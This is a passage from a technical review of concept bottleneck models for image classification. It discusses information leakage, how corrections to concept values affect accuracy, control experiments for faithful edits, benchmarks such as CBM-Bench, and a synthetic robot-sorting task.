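The most direct remedy is to penalise variation in a concept's value that the concept doesn't explain. Almudévar and colleagues give each yes-or-no concept a target value of 3 when present and −3 when absent, and penalise the squared distance from the target. All black-winged birds then get nearly the same value for that concept, and a person editing it can enter that value instead of an improvised percentile.

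To test this, they left some relevant attributes off the concept list and measured how much the concept values still revealed about them. The table compares a standard CBM with their model at its strongest penalty. "Hidden information" is the share of uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the concept values remove, beyond what the recorded concepts explain.

| Dataset | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, penalised | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, penalised |
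|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty worked completely on the two datasets of simple objects but only slightly on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the simple objects collapsed, which shows how much the standard models had relied on information outside the concept list.

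A low score for hidden information can also be misleading. With a weaker penalty, the score on Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. The listed concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 30%, so the remaining hidden information was evidently enough to identify the shapes.

The standard CBM's error sometimes rose as an oracle corrected more concepts on the photographs. The penalised models improved more reliably, and weak or medium penalties worked best when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where little information had leaked, the methods performed almost identically.

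*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* proposes a broader penalty on the total information that concept values carry about the input. On AwA2, a jointly trained soft CBM was 87.6% accurate without corrections and averaged 84.8% along its intervention curve, so correct edits made it worse on average. With the penalty, it was 87.8% accurate without corrections and averaged 91.5% along the curve.

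The figures for CUB are harder to interpret. The penalty raised the average along the curve from 54.4% to 65.6%, but the paper reports that the penalised model's accuracy was 72.7% without corrections and rose steadily with them. A rising curve can't average less than its starting point, so the two sets of figures must come from different models or use different scales.

The paper's leakage results depend on the oracle impurity score, which fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft joint model on CUB. But an independently trained hard CBM, which has the least opportunity to leak, scored 3.8. This supports Parisini and colleagues' criticism that the score doesn't distinguish models that leak from models that don't.

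*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) turned the concepts-task score into a training penalty. Its model, f-CBM, classifies news articles from text and images. f-CBM also replaces the usual linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept, which reduces the pressure to encode hidden information in the concept values.

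The concept "athletic performance" illustrates the problem. Early in training, its value was highest for sports articles, as it should be, but it also separated articles about food, music and technology. By the end of training, those three groups had almost merged. On the news data, f-CBM had a leakage score of 0.005, compared with 0.027 for independent training and nearly 0.4 for two other designs. Its accuracy was 97.7%, versus 98.5% for an unrestricted model.

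Moreau and colleagues conclude that f-CBM is the only method that reliably benefits from interventions. In their test, its accuracy rose as the oracle corrected more concepts. One rival's accuracy fell, another's barely changed, and the independently trained model's rose at first and then fell slightly.

That is a broad conclusion from one dataset with four classes, on which f-CBM had at most 2.3 percentage points left to gain. The "recorded" concept values were similarity scores computed by other neural networks, so each correction replaced one model's output with another's, and no reader of the article could have supplied it. Leakage also seems to be only part of the explanation, because the independent model had a low leakage score and its accuracy still slipped.

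### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need, so real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the task label depends on something in the image that no listed concept describes, a model restricted to those concepts can't be accurate, so the missing information has to reach the label predictor somehow.

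On this view, the model with the black wings went wrong in where it stored the species clue. If the clue sat somewhere that an edit does not overwrite, a user could confirm the wings without losing it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the leftover part of the representation, r, holds the label information that the concepts lack, so that I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).
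- **Localisation:** the evidence that a concept gives about the label sits in the part that an edit to that concept changes.

The proposed training objective adds a term for the label loss after a full oracle correction:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept predictor's output with every concept set to its recorded value. After this correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts c and the leftover r. Its lowest possible log loss is H(y | c, r), which equals H(y | c) − I(y; r | c). The data determine H(y | c), so training can lower this minimum only by making r more informative about y given c. A plain CBM has no r, so minimizing this loss amounts to independent training.

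The main experiments used a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled values alongside the 22 concepts reached 73.3% when trained with the new term, and predicted the concepts about as well as the CBM. Oracle correction also raised the hybrid model's accuracy. Large hybrid models trained without the term hardly responded to correction on this task, and neither did CEMs trained without random corrections.

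The earlier results support the argument about accuracy. When Almudévar and colleagues removed all the hidden information from their models of simple objects, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 25% and 30%. They suggest that future work add a separate variable for the missing information, which is close to what the hybrid model does.

The case for localisation is weaker, because the mathematical argument for the new term assumes that edits are already localised. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that optimising for localisation directly is often intractable, but hypothesises that it emerges anyway because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and reading a concept from the place where edits put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

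One experiment offers some support. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept penalty, picked 22 of its internal units, and trained it with the new term as if those units were concepts. The network began to respond to corrections, and the units learned to predict the concepts moderately well even without correction. But the experiment also shows that a network can learn to use correct values simply because training supplies them.

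The new term also fails when the model has no separate channel for information the concepts leave out. With only 9 of 85 concepts on AwA2, jointly trained models with one probability per concept started out more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy initially fell as the oracle corrected them, which is the black-wings problem again. Even a separate channel doesn't guarantee safe edits when a user corrects only a few concepts, since Verghese and colleagues found that training for full corrections didn't reliably prevent harm from partial ones.

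Espinosa Zarlenga also answers the objection that leaky models are less interpretable. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid's label predictor were also in the independent model's top five. The average was 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts, and only 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the new term. The hybrid seems to rank the concepts much as a clean model does. However, this comparison leaves out the combined effect of the 500 extra values, which must be large because they account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

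Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Such a model can't fully explain why the bird belongs to its species, but its prediction depends only on the concept values, so a user who sees those values and the weights can reproduce it exactly. In the hybrid model, a user could find all 22 concepts correct and the predicted species wrong, and have no concept value left to correct.

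Separated leakage is therefore easier to defend when users edit to correct mistakes, because it can give more accurate labels before and after an edit, than when they ask "what if" questions. The new term trains the model only on true concept values, so an edit that gives a black-winged bird white wings may contradict the information still in the extra channel. The next section covers tests of how models respond to deliberately wrong values like these.

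### Edits to unusual inputs

Leaving hidden information in place may also severely weaken interventions when an input differs from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes this, citing *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), which studied the problem.

A CEM computes both of a concept's vectors from the photograph, so if blur has distorted both, the label predictor still receives distorted input even after the user corrects every concept. In a plain CBM, correcting every concept removes the effect of a blurred or badly lit photograph on the predicted label.

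The 2025 paper's alternative, MixCEM, splits each concept's representation into a part tied to the concept and a leftover part. During training it randomly drops the leftover part, so the label predictor also learns to work without it. Espinosa Zarlenga used the same technique in 2026 on a dataset of scene photographs with only about 20 images per class, dropping 75% of the leftover values at a time to make the model less likely to memorise its training images.

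The 2026 experiments on benign leakage do not measure this risk, because their test images came from the same datasets as their training images. The risk matters to anyone who plans to rely on edits, because a model is most likely to get concepts wrong, and a user is most likely to intervene, when a photograph is unusual.

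## Control experiments for faithful edits

Accuracy can rise after an edit for reasons other than the concept's meaning. The edit may have replaced an unusual number with one that the label predictor handles better, or strengthened the evidence for many concepts at once. Whoever chose the edit may also have known the label and revealed it through the choice.

A control experiment repeats the edit with its meaning removed or reversed and keeps everything else as similar as possible. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the original edit, the meaning did not cause the gain. For example, Skirzyński and colleagues isolate the side effects of overwriting by supplying the value the model already predicts (see the next section).

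### False values

The simplest control is to give the model false concept values. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both true and false values.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* applies this test to a standard CBM, a CEM and its own model, LDCBM. LDCBM is a standard CBM with an extra training term that encourages the network's internal filters to form groups that respond together. On CUB, supplying true concept values improved LDCBM's accuracy nearly as much as the standard CBM's, but improved the CEM's less. When the oracle made every concept false, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the CEM. The results were similar on AwA2 and CelebA. The CEM's smaller changes in accuracy fit its design, in which some evidence about the image reaches the label predictor whichever vector an edit selects.

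The paper links LDCBM's strong response to its well-organised filters, which it measures with a "concept integrity score". Its own figures give little support for this link. On CelebA, the standard CBM had the lowest integrity score (0.34, against 0.37 for the CEM and 0.40 for LDCBM), yet it gained the most from true concept values. Each curve also comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

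False values are most informative for models like the CEM, which have an extra channel. In a plain CBM, the label predictor's only input is the concept values, so replacing all of them with false ones will almost certainly ruin accuracy.

A drop in accuracy under false concept values is also weak evidence of faithfulness unless accuracy rises under true ones. In the black-wings example, confirming that the wings are black on every photograph cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. Falsely setting the concept to 0 gives a logit of −16, so the model always answers "species A" and is again right half the time. Someone who tested only false values would conclude that this leaky model used the concept properly.

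The imagined model with random codes for bird species would also pass in both directions, so passing doesn't show that the concepts mean anything.

### Shuffled concept labels

Shuffling tests whether it matters which concepts an edit changes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to MM-CBM, a model built on CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with text. MM-CBM scores a photograph and each class name on the same list of concepts, then picks the class that matches best. The list has 370 concepts for CUB and 4,751 for ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

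These scores have no natural maximum, so Shi and colleagues edited them by adding a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled as present in the image. The amount was a multiple of δ, the 90th percentile of the model's positive scores. For the control, they shuffled the labels across concepts but raised the same number of concepts in each image, so an edit meant for "red beak" might raise "webbed feet" instead.

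| Edit | Accuracy on CUB | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | 81.74% |
| Add 0.5δ to concepts labelled present | 83.16% | 87.06% |
| Add 0.5δ, labels shuffled | 53.54% | 81.08% |
| Add 1δ to concepts labelled present | 77.22% | 84.69% |
| Add 2δ to concepts labelled present | 71.74% | 77.26% |
| Replace all scores with the 0/1 labels | 58.64% | 49.41% |

The shuffled edits also raised a batch of scores, but they lowered accuracy by 23 points on CUB and by slightly less than one point on ImageNet. The gain from the matched edits therefore depends on which concept scores they raise.

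The benefit of a matched edit may still not depend on what is in the photograph. Shi and colleagues labeled concepts with an object detector, but they gave it only the concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class and counted every other concept as absent. A matched edit can therefore raise only concepts associated with the right answer, and would probably help even if the detector marked every listed concept as present.

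They describe this procedure for training images, but another of their experiments suggests that they also applied it to the test images. They took a version of the ImageNet model and deleted every concept not on the true class's list. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 points for the matched edit. The only information the deletion added was which class's list to use. Shuffling destroys this clue along with the meaning, so the control cannot show which of them produced the gain.

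Accuracy fell sharply in the last row of the table, which is the closest to a standard oracle test. Shi and colleagues argue that full replacement discards the strength of each score, gives the model unfamiliar inputs and treats every undetected concept as absent. A human audit supports the last point, since 72.9% of sampled high-scoring concepts outside the true class's list were visibly present in the image. These are good reasons not to dismiss the model, but they also mean its response to "correction" depends heavily on the form of the edit. The shuffled control covers only the mildest form, which was also the most successful.

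### Removing and keeping concepts

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the concepts that MM-CBM displays as its reasons determine its answers. For each image, they ranked the concepts by how much they contributed to the matching score, then either removed the top few or kept only those. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen concepts that also contributed positively.

| Test | CUB, top concepts | CUB, random concepts | ImageNet, top concepts | ImageNet, random concepts |
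|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 43.16% | 58.79% | 59.91% | 74.51% |
| Remove three | 7.58% | 27.24% | 12.87% | 47.80% |
| Keep only three | 72.59% | 57.24% | 79.16% | 54.91% |
| Keep only five | 76.46% | 75.04% | 81.72% | 76.42% |

Each prediction typically uses only about ten concepts, so a random selection often includes important ones, which makes it a demanding comparison. The top concepts still mattered considerably more than the randomly chosen ones.

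Some of this follows from the arithmetic. MM-CBM adds up only the five largest contributions when it scores a class, so keeping those five should nearly always preserve the answer. Removing the largest terms from a sum is also the quickest way to reduce it. The test is useful for checking that a displayed explanation matches the calculation, but it does not use the concepts' names, so swapping "red beak" and "webbed feet" in the display would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

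### Edits that give away the answer

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept list with ordinary text. A multimodal language model writes several captions for each photograph, a filter removes class names, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone.

They identified the phrases that matter for each class by masking phrases in the captions of training images that the classifier got right and measuring how far the true class's score fell. They grouped similar phrases and ranked the groups by the total fall. For the edit test, they selected the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and inserted the top-ranked phrase for the true class into every caption of each test image from those classes.

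| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

Cagliyan and colleagues present these gains as evidence of faithfulness, but their procedure requires the true class to choose the phrase, and it picks the one that most strongly supports that class in the classifier being tested. They report no check that the phrase fits the photograph. If every class had a different top phrase, a classifier that ignored the original caption and used only the inserted words could score 100%.

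The gains therefore show only that inserted text can change the model's prediction. They don't show that someone unsure of the species could have achieved the same improvement. Perhaps more surprisingly, the model still misclassified 44.5% of the CUB images after such a strong hint.

If the person choosing an edit knows the correct label, the edit may raise accuracy by revealing that label, so a test of faithful use needs edits chosen without knowing it. For example, when a classifier gives similar scores to two sparrow species, an experimenter could show a viewer the photograph and the top phrases for both species, in random order and without the species names, and ask which phrases fit. If inserting only those phrases raises accuracy, the improvement comes from what is visible in the photograph.

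Two more runs would help interpret the result. Inserting the top phrase of a wrong class would show how much a phrase can change the prediction when it doesn't help identify the correct class. Rewording the phrase would test more directly whether the classifier uses its meaning. If it does, "streaked breast" and "stripes on the chest" should have about the same effect.

An easier control, which needs no viewer, works for models with a fixed list of concepts. The oracle edits the model's concepts for each photograph using the labels of another photograph from the same class. This keeps the information about the class but removes whatever was specific to the original photograph. If accuracy rises as much as it does with the photograph's own labels, information about the class is enough to explain the gain. The standard version of CUB labels concepts by species, so the swap would change nothing,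 and oracle gains there can't show that a model benefits from the details of a particular photograph.

### What the concept predictor looks at

The controls so far change what the label predictor receives. Researchers separately check whether the concept predictor bases each value on the right part of the image. They usually use a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output.

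Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of their saliency methods highlighted the leg. This was true of both the joint and the independent model, although the researchers thought independent training might be the only scheme to meet their other requirements, including support for edits.

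Later studies found similar problems. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models can predict a concept about a bird's bill without seeing the bill. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points to the labels as a cause. When all chest X-rays of a class shared the same concept labels, the model used much the same image features for every concept.

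Saliency maps are only estimates, so other researchers change the image itself. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), tested whether a concept's predicted value changes when something outside its region changes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* gives an example of the reverse test, masking the parts of a bird that several concepts describe. The scores for some of those concepts rose, and the model still correctly identified the bird as a green violetear.

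The same paper also masked the backgrounds of CUB photographs. The standard CBM's species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%, while its concept accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 85.3%. Some of that loss may occur because the network was trained on ordinary photographs, which differ from images of birds on blank backgrounds.

The image regions that the concept predictor relies on matter even though an edit overwrites its output, because users rarely correct every concept. Suppose the predictor classifies a bird as a crow from its overall shape and then fills in the usual concepts for a crow. If the bird is really a raven, most of the values that distinguish the two species will be wrong together. If a user corrects only the beak, the other values will still indicate a crow, so the answer may not change even if the edit is faithful.

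### CBM-Bench

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, combined several of these checks into a benchmark. They applied it to six models trained with concept labels, including a standard CBM, a CEM and three models with hard concepts. For these models, the benchmark measures:

- grounding, or whether concept predictions depend on the right image region
- leakage, using the concepts-task score described in the previous section
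- purity, or whether each recorded concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other
- output completeness, or how accuracy changes as concepts are removed or restored
- semantic coherence, or whether the regions highlighted for a concept look alike across images.

The main grounding measure is the Energy Pointing Game (EPG) score. It is the share of a saliency map's positive weight that falls inside the region marked for the concept:

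EPG = (positive weight inside the region) / (positive weight in the whole image)

Five of the six models predicted at least 95% of concept values correctly on every dataset, yet their EPG scores were low. The table gives the range of EPG scores across all six models for three saliency methods. A saliency map spread evenly over the image would score roughly the average part size, which the table also includes, using the sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for the training images.

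| Dataset | Average part size | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | – | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet (animals and objects) | 7.3% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part (animals and objects) | 5.4% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

On Pascal-Part, two of the three methods score barely above an even spread. On PartImageNet, scores reach about three times those of an even spread, which is still weak grounding. For CUB, the paper lists mask sizes only for whole birds, so the score apparently measures whether the model focused on any part of the bird, which is an easier test than whether it focused on a specific part such as the wing.

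The scores are not a reliable way to rank models. On CUB, the rankings from Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient had almost no correlation (−0.03), and on Pascal-Part the correlation was −0.37.

The benchmark also includes SUB, an existing set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute has been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases and stopped predicting the old one in 50–61%. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that models memorise a list of concepts for each species. This matters for "what if" questions because a model that can't recognise an unusual combination of attributes has probably never learned to treat those attributes separately.

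PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier trained on the recorded concepts reached about 12% accuracy. The three hard models reached 9–10%. The soft ones reached 71–75%, so most of their accuracy must come from information beyond the recorded concepts. If an oracle corrected every concept in the standard soft CBM, its accuracy would probably fall from 71% to 12% or less, because the label predictor would receive only the recorded values.

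Alshami and colleagues did not run that edit. CBM-Bench emphasizes interventions but never corrects a concept and measures the result. SUB changes the image, and the grounding, leakage and purity scores involve no edit. The closest test is output completeness, which sets concepts to zero in order of importance and tracks accuracy. The area under that curve on CUB was 0.10 for the standard CBM and 0.47 for the CEM, so the CEM kept far more of its accuracy as concepts were set to zero. This is consistent with its weaker response to false values. But setting a concept to zero only tests removing it, or at best tests a false edit when zero means "absent".

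The benchmark does report an "intervention risk", defined as

risk = leakage + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

Alshami and colleagues call this a heuristic. It weights its three parts equally, and they do not test whether higher risk predicts worse results from edits. It also depends on the saliency method, because EPG does. Hard models had lower risk, but on PartImageNet they were nearly useless as classifiers. Alshami and colleagues leave broader studies of user interventions to future work.

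### Concepts added to an existing network

A post-hoc CBM starts with a trained network. The designer freezes it, adds a layer that reads concepts from its internal activations, and trains a new label predictor on those concepts. The concept labels usually come from another dataset or a vision-language model, because the original training images have none.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept layer with random projections, each a meaningless weighted sum of the activations. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added more projections. Models with named concepts did only slightly better than models of the same size with random projections.

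The label predictor can work as an ordinary classifier, as can the linear models that Tapli and colleagues criticised. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random projections are almost always enough for the label predictor to recover the activations and classify the image as the original network would have.

For a more revealing test, they used synthetic pictures of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, with 36 classes. They compared the learned label predictor with a fixed rule that correctly maps true concepts to classes, and fed the rule predicted concepts. This reverses an oracle edit, which feeds true concepts to a learned label predictor. Unlike a learned predictor, the fixed rule can't compensate for predicted concepts that don't mean what they should.

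| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, learned predictor | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (vision model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

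With concepts from Grounding DINO, the correct rule did barely better than chance (about 3%), although 85% of the individual concept values were right. Results from the learned predictor showed no sign of this problem. Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but systematic errors, such as reporting a boat whenever the labelling model detects water, did not average out.

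Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so geometric shapes on white backgrounds are an unusually hard test for it, and the 4% is not an estimate of how such models perform on real images. The fixed rule also requires a task in which the concepts determine the class in a known way, which rules out most medical uses. Where the rule is available, it can expose a model whose label predictor has learned to work around bad concepts.

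### What each control can detect

The table includes the two controls proposed above, the label swap and the blind choice of edits.

| Control | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give false values | The model bypasses its concepts | Concepts whose names mean nothing |
| Shuffle labels across concepts | Any increase in concept scores helps, whichever concepts it affects | Matched labels that reveal the class |
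| Remove or keep the top concepts | The displayed reasons do not drive the answer | Wrong names, and concept values that carry hidden information |
| Swap labels within a class | The gain needs only information about the class | Errors that all images of the class share |
| Choose edits without knowing the label | The choice of edit reveals the answer | A concept predictor that uses the wrong evidence |
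| Check saliency maps | The concept predictor looks at the wrong region | The right region read for the wrong feature, and faults in the label predictor |
| Change one attribute in the image | The concept predictor has memorised lists for each class | A label predictor that responds badly to edits |
| Use a fixed, correct label rule | The learned label predictor hides bad concepts | A learned label predictor that misuses good concepts |

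## Synthetic tasks where the correct concepts are known

Nobody knows the exact rule that connects concepts to labels in photographs of birds or skin lesions. When corrections fail to help, it is hard to tell whether the concept list was incomplete, the concept labels were wrong or the model used the concepts badly. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem in *Measuring What Matters* by writing the rule themselves and generating images to match. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the concept list or the source of the corrections, and measure the effect on accuracy.

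### The robot task

The model has to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. Skirzyński and colleagues adapted the task from a psychology experiment on how explaining things helps people discover patterns. Each robot gets a score:

score = 6 × n + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5

Here n is how many of these five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with two of the five features, plus pointy feet and knees, scores 12 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5, so it is a Glorp with probability 0.89. About 92% of robots have scores further from zero than this, which makes their type almost certain. The two types are equally common.

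Skirzyński and colleagues trained the models on 3,800 images of 32 × 32 pixels and tested them on 10,000 others. They repeated the main experiments ten times with new data. At 32 × 32 pixels, the concept predictor does no better than chance at recognising knees.

They compared five concept sets:

| Concept set | Number of concepts | Source of the concepts | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
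| True | 7 | The rule | The generator |
| Listed from a sample | 12 | Foot types visible in the training images, plus the other six true concepts | The generator |
| Machine-labelled | 12 | Same as the row above | Automated tool |
| Written by a language model | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Automated tool |
| CLIP words | 12 | A general vocabulary | Automated tool |

The true concept set omits elbows, although the rule uses them. Under this rule, a model given perfect values for the other seven concepts can reach about 93% accuracy, compared with 99% if it were also given the elbow concept.

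The four architectures were a standard CBM with logistic regression as its label predictor, a CEM, a ProbCBM and an ECBM. A ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution, so it can express uncertainty. An ECBM learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, and predicts the concepts and label that best fit the image. For the three automated concept sets, the standard CBM was a label-free CBM.

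Corrections came from an oracle, a simulated expert that was right 80% of the time on every concept, or a language model that was shown the robot. A program selected robots for correction if their predicted type was reasonably likely to change. For each robot, it allowed corrections to at most one, at most three, or all of the concepts.

None of these sources is a person. The experiments can show that a particular fault is enough to make corrections fail, because nothing else changed. They can't show how common the fault is in real tasks, or whether people would notice it, trust the model's answer or make better decisions with the model's help. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to transfer to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it, but someone has to check each task for that mechanism. The team's public Python package, *Concept Benchmark*, is on PyPI and lets others vary the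 rule, the concepts and the label noise.

### A concept missing from the list

With oracle corrections, the standard CBM gave these results:

| Concept set | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Listed from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% | 53.6% |

A black-box network reached 88% accuracy. The corrected CBM was more accurate than the black box only when it used the true concepts, which brought it within about a point of the 93% limit. With concepts listed from a sample, correction helped just as much (8.1 points, against 7.5 with the true concepts), but the corrected model was still less accurate than the black box.

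The difference arose because the training images showed only six of the ten foot types. The rule depends only on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but someone labelling the drawings might instead list the shapes they see, such as "flat square" or "pointy rounded". The second concept set has one concept for each of the six foot types shown and none for "pointy".

Suppose two robots each have knees, no elbows and three of the five features counted by n. One has pointy three-sided feet, so it scores 18 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 6.5 and is a Glorp. The other has flat L-shaped feet, so it scores −1.5 and is a Drent. Neither foot type appeared in training, so the correct value of all six foot concepts is 0 for both robots. If the robots are otherwise identical, the label predictor receives the same concept values for both and must give the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. No edit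 can fix this, because every value is already correct.

After correction, the CBM classified about 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. The rule limits accuracy on the second group to about 77%, so better corrections would not have helped. The list needed a more general concept. *Chat-CBM* (2025) lets users add or remove concepts after training, as well as correct them, by replacing the usual label predictor with a language model that reads the concepts as text.

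The CEM has room for extra information that could make up for the gap, but it used that information less well on robots with unfamiliar feet. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell pointy feet from flat ones using the CEM's vectors for the six foot concepts. On robots with unfamiliar feet, it was right at least 99% of the time, so the vectors did contain the information. But a classifier trained on the familiar feet was right only 30% to 90% of the time on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. The CEM's own label predictor also responded much less to the difference between pointy and flat feet when the foot type was new. Before any correction, the CEM classified about 90% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, and between 71% and 83% of the others.

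Missing concepts can also make correct edits harmful. Verghese and colleagues studied this in models with an extra channel for unlisted information. The concept list in their synthetic task included five concepts and omitted between two and fifteen. The more the label depended on the omitted concepts, the more correcting the whole list tended to raise the model's loss, and the more correction orders included a harmful step. They found the same pattern on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. They attribute it to the extra channel keeping its old value when a user edits a concept, so the label predictor may receive a combination that did not occur in training.

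When Verghese and colleagues trained the models on CUB to do well after a full correction, 91% of the correction orders they sampled still raised the loss at some point, though the worst rise averaged only 0.005. When they added a penalty on such rises, the share of harmful orders fell to 51% and the average worst rise fell to 0.0004.

### Machine-labelled concepts and the own-answers control

The machine-labelled set has the same 12 concepts as the list drawn from a sample, but its training labels come from an automated tool. Replacing this model's predicted concepts with their true values reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance. The true values might have been useless or misleading to a label predictor trained on bad labels, or overwriting itself might have lowered accuracy, whatever the new value was.

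Skirzyński and colleagues separated these with a control that gives the model its own answers:

1. Select the same robots and the same concepts as in the real test.
2. Take the model's predicted probability for each selected concept and round it to 0 or 1.
3. Enter the rounded value in the way a real correction would be entered. In the label-free CBM, "present" becomes the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores and "absent" the 5th.
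4. Run the label predictor again and compare its accuracy on those robots with its accuracy before the edit.

This procedure doesn't change any yes-or-no answers, so any loss of accuracy comes from the overwriting. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the edited robots only. Each figure is the average of three settings: correcting up to one concept, up to three, and all of them.

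| Concept set | CBM, own answers | CBM, true values | CEM, own answers | CEM, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Listed from a sample | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| CLIP words | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

In the first two rows, the standard CBM already works with yes-or-no values, so substituting its own answers changes nothing and the whole gain comes from the true values. In the last three rows, substituting the model's own answers does about as much harm as substituting the true values, so most of the damage comes from discarding the exact score. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this damage to leakage, because the edit erased what the exact scores had revealed about the robot's type.

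The CEM's results with true concepts show why the two columns have to be compared. The CEM loses 16.4 points from overwriting there as well, but it gains 18.0 when the new values are correct, so the correct values add 34.4 points. With machine-labelled concepts, they add only 2.6. The CEM's losses in the last three rows also affect few robots, because the program selected only about 5% of them for correction.

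The ECBM lost more than 40 points on the edited robots with every automated concept set, and again, setting concepts to the model's own answers did about as much harm as setting them to the true values. Leakage through the concepts is a poor explanation in this case. An ECBM predicts the label directly from the image until someone edits a concept, and from the concepts afterwards. The direct route works here, so an edit does harm by switching the model to the concept route, which doesn't work.

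The control also leaves another possible explanation for the label-free CBM's result. Replacing a middling score with the 5th or 95th percentile removes hidden information, but it also gives the label predictor more extreme values than it usually receives. Retraining the label predictor on the rounded scores would help separate these two effects. If accuracy recovered, the unfamiliar values were the main problem. If it stayed low, the model depended on the lost information.

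Small drawings of robots may be an unusually hard case for automated labelling. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared automated labels with recorded ones on three datasets. On computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, CLIP was the best of three tools overall, but only 32% of the concepts it marked as present were there, and it found only 30% of those that were. On CUB, the object detector Grounding DINO reached 97% and 90% on the same two measures. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pictures were too unlike the images the tools had learned from. A label-free CBM trained on the poor CLIP labels still scored 0.96 out of 1 on the task label, with high leakage, so its accuracy on the task did not show that its concepts were poor.

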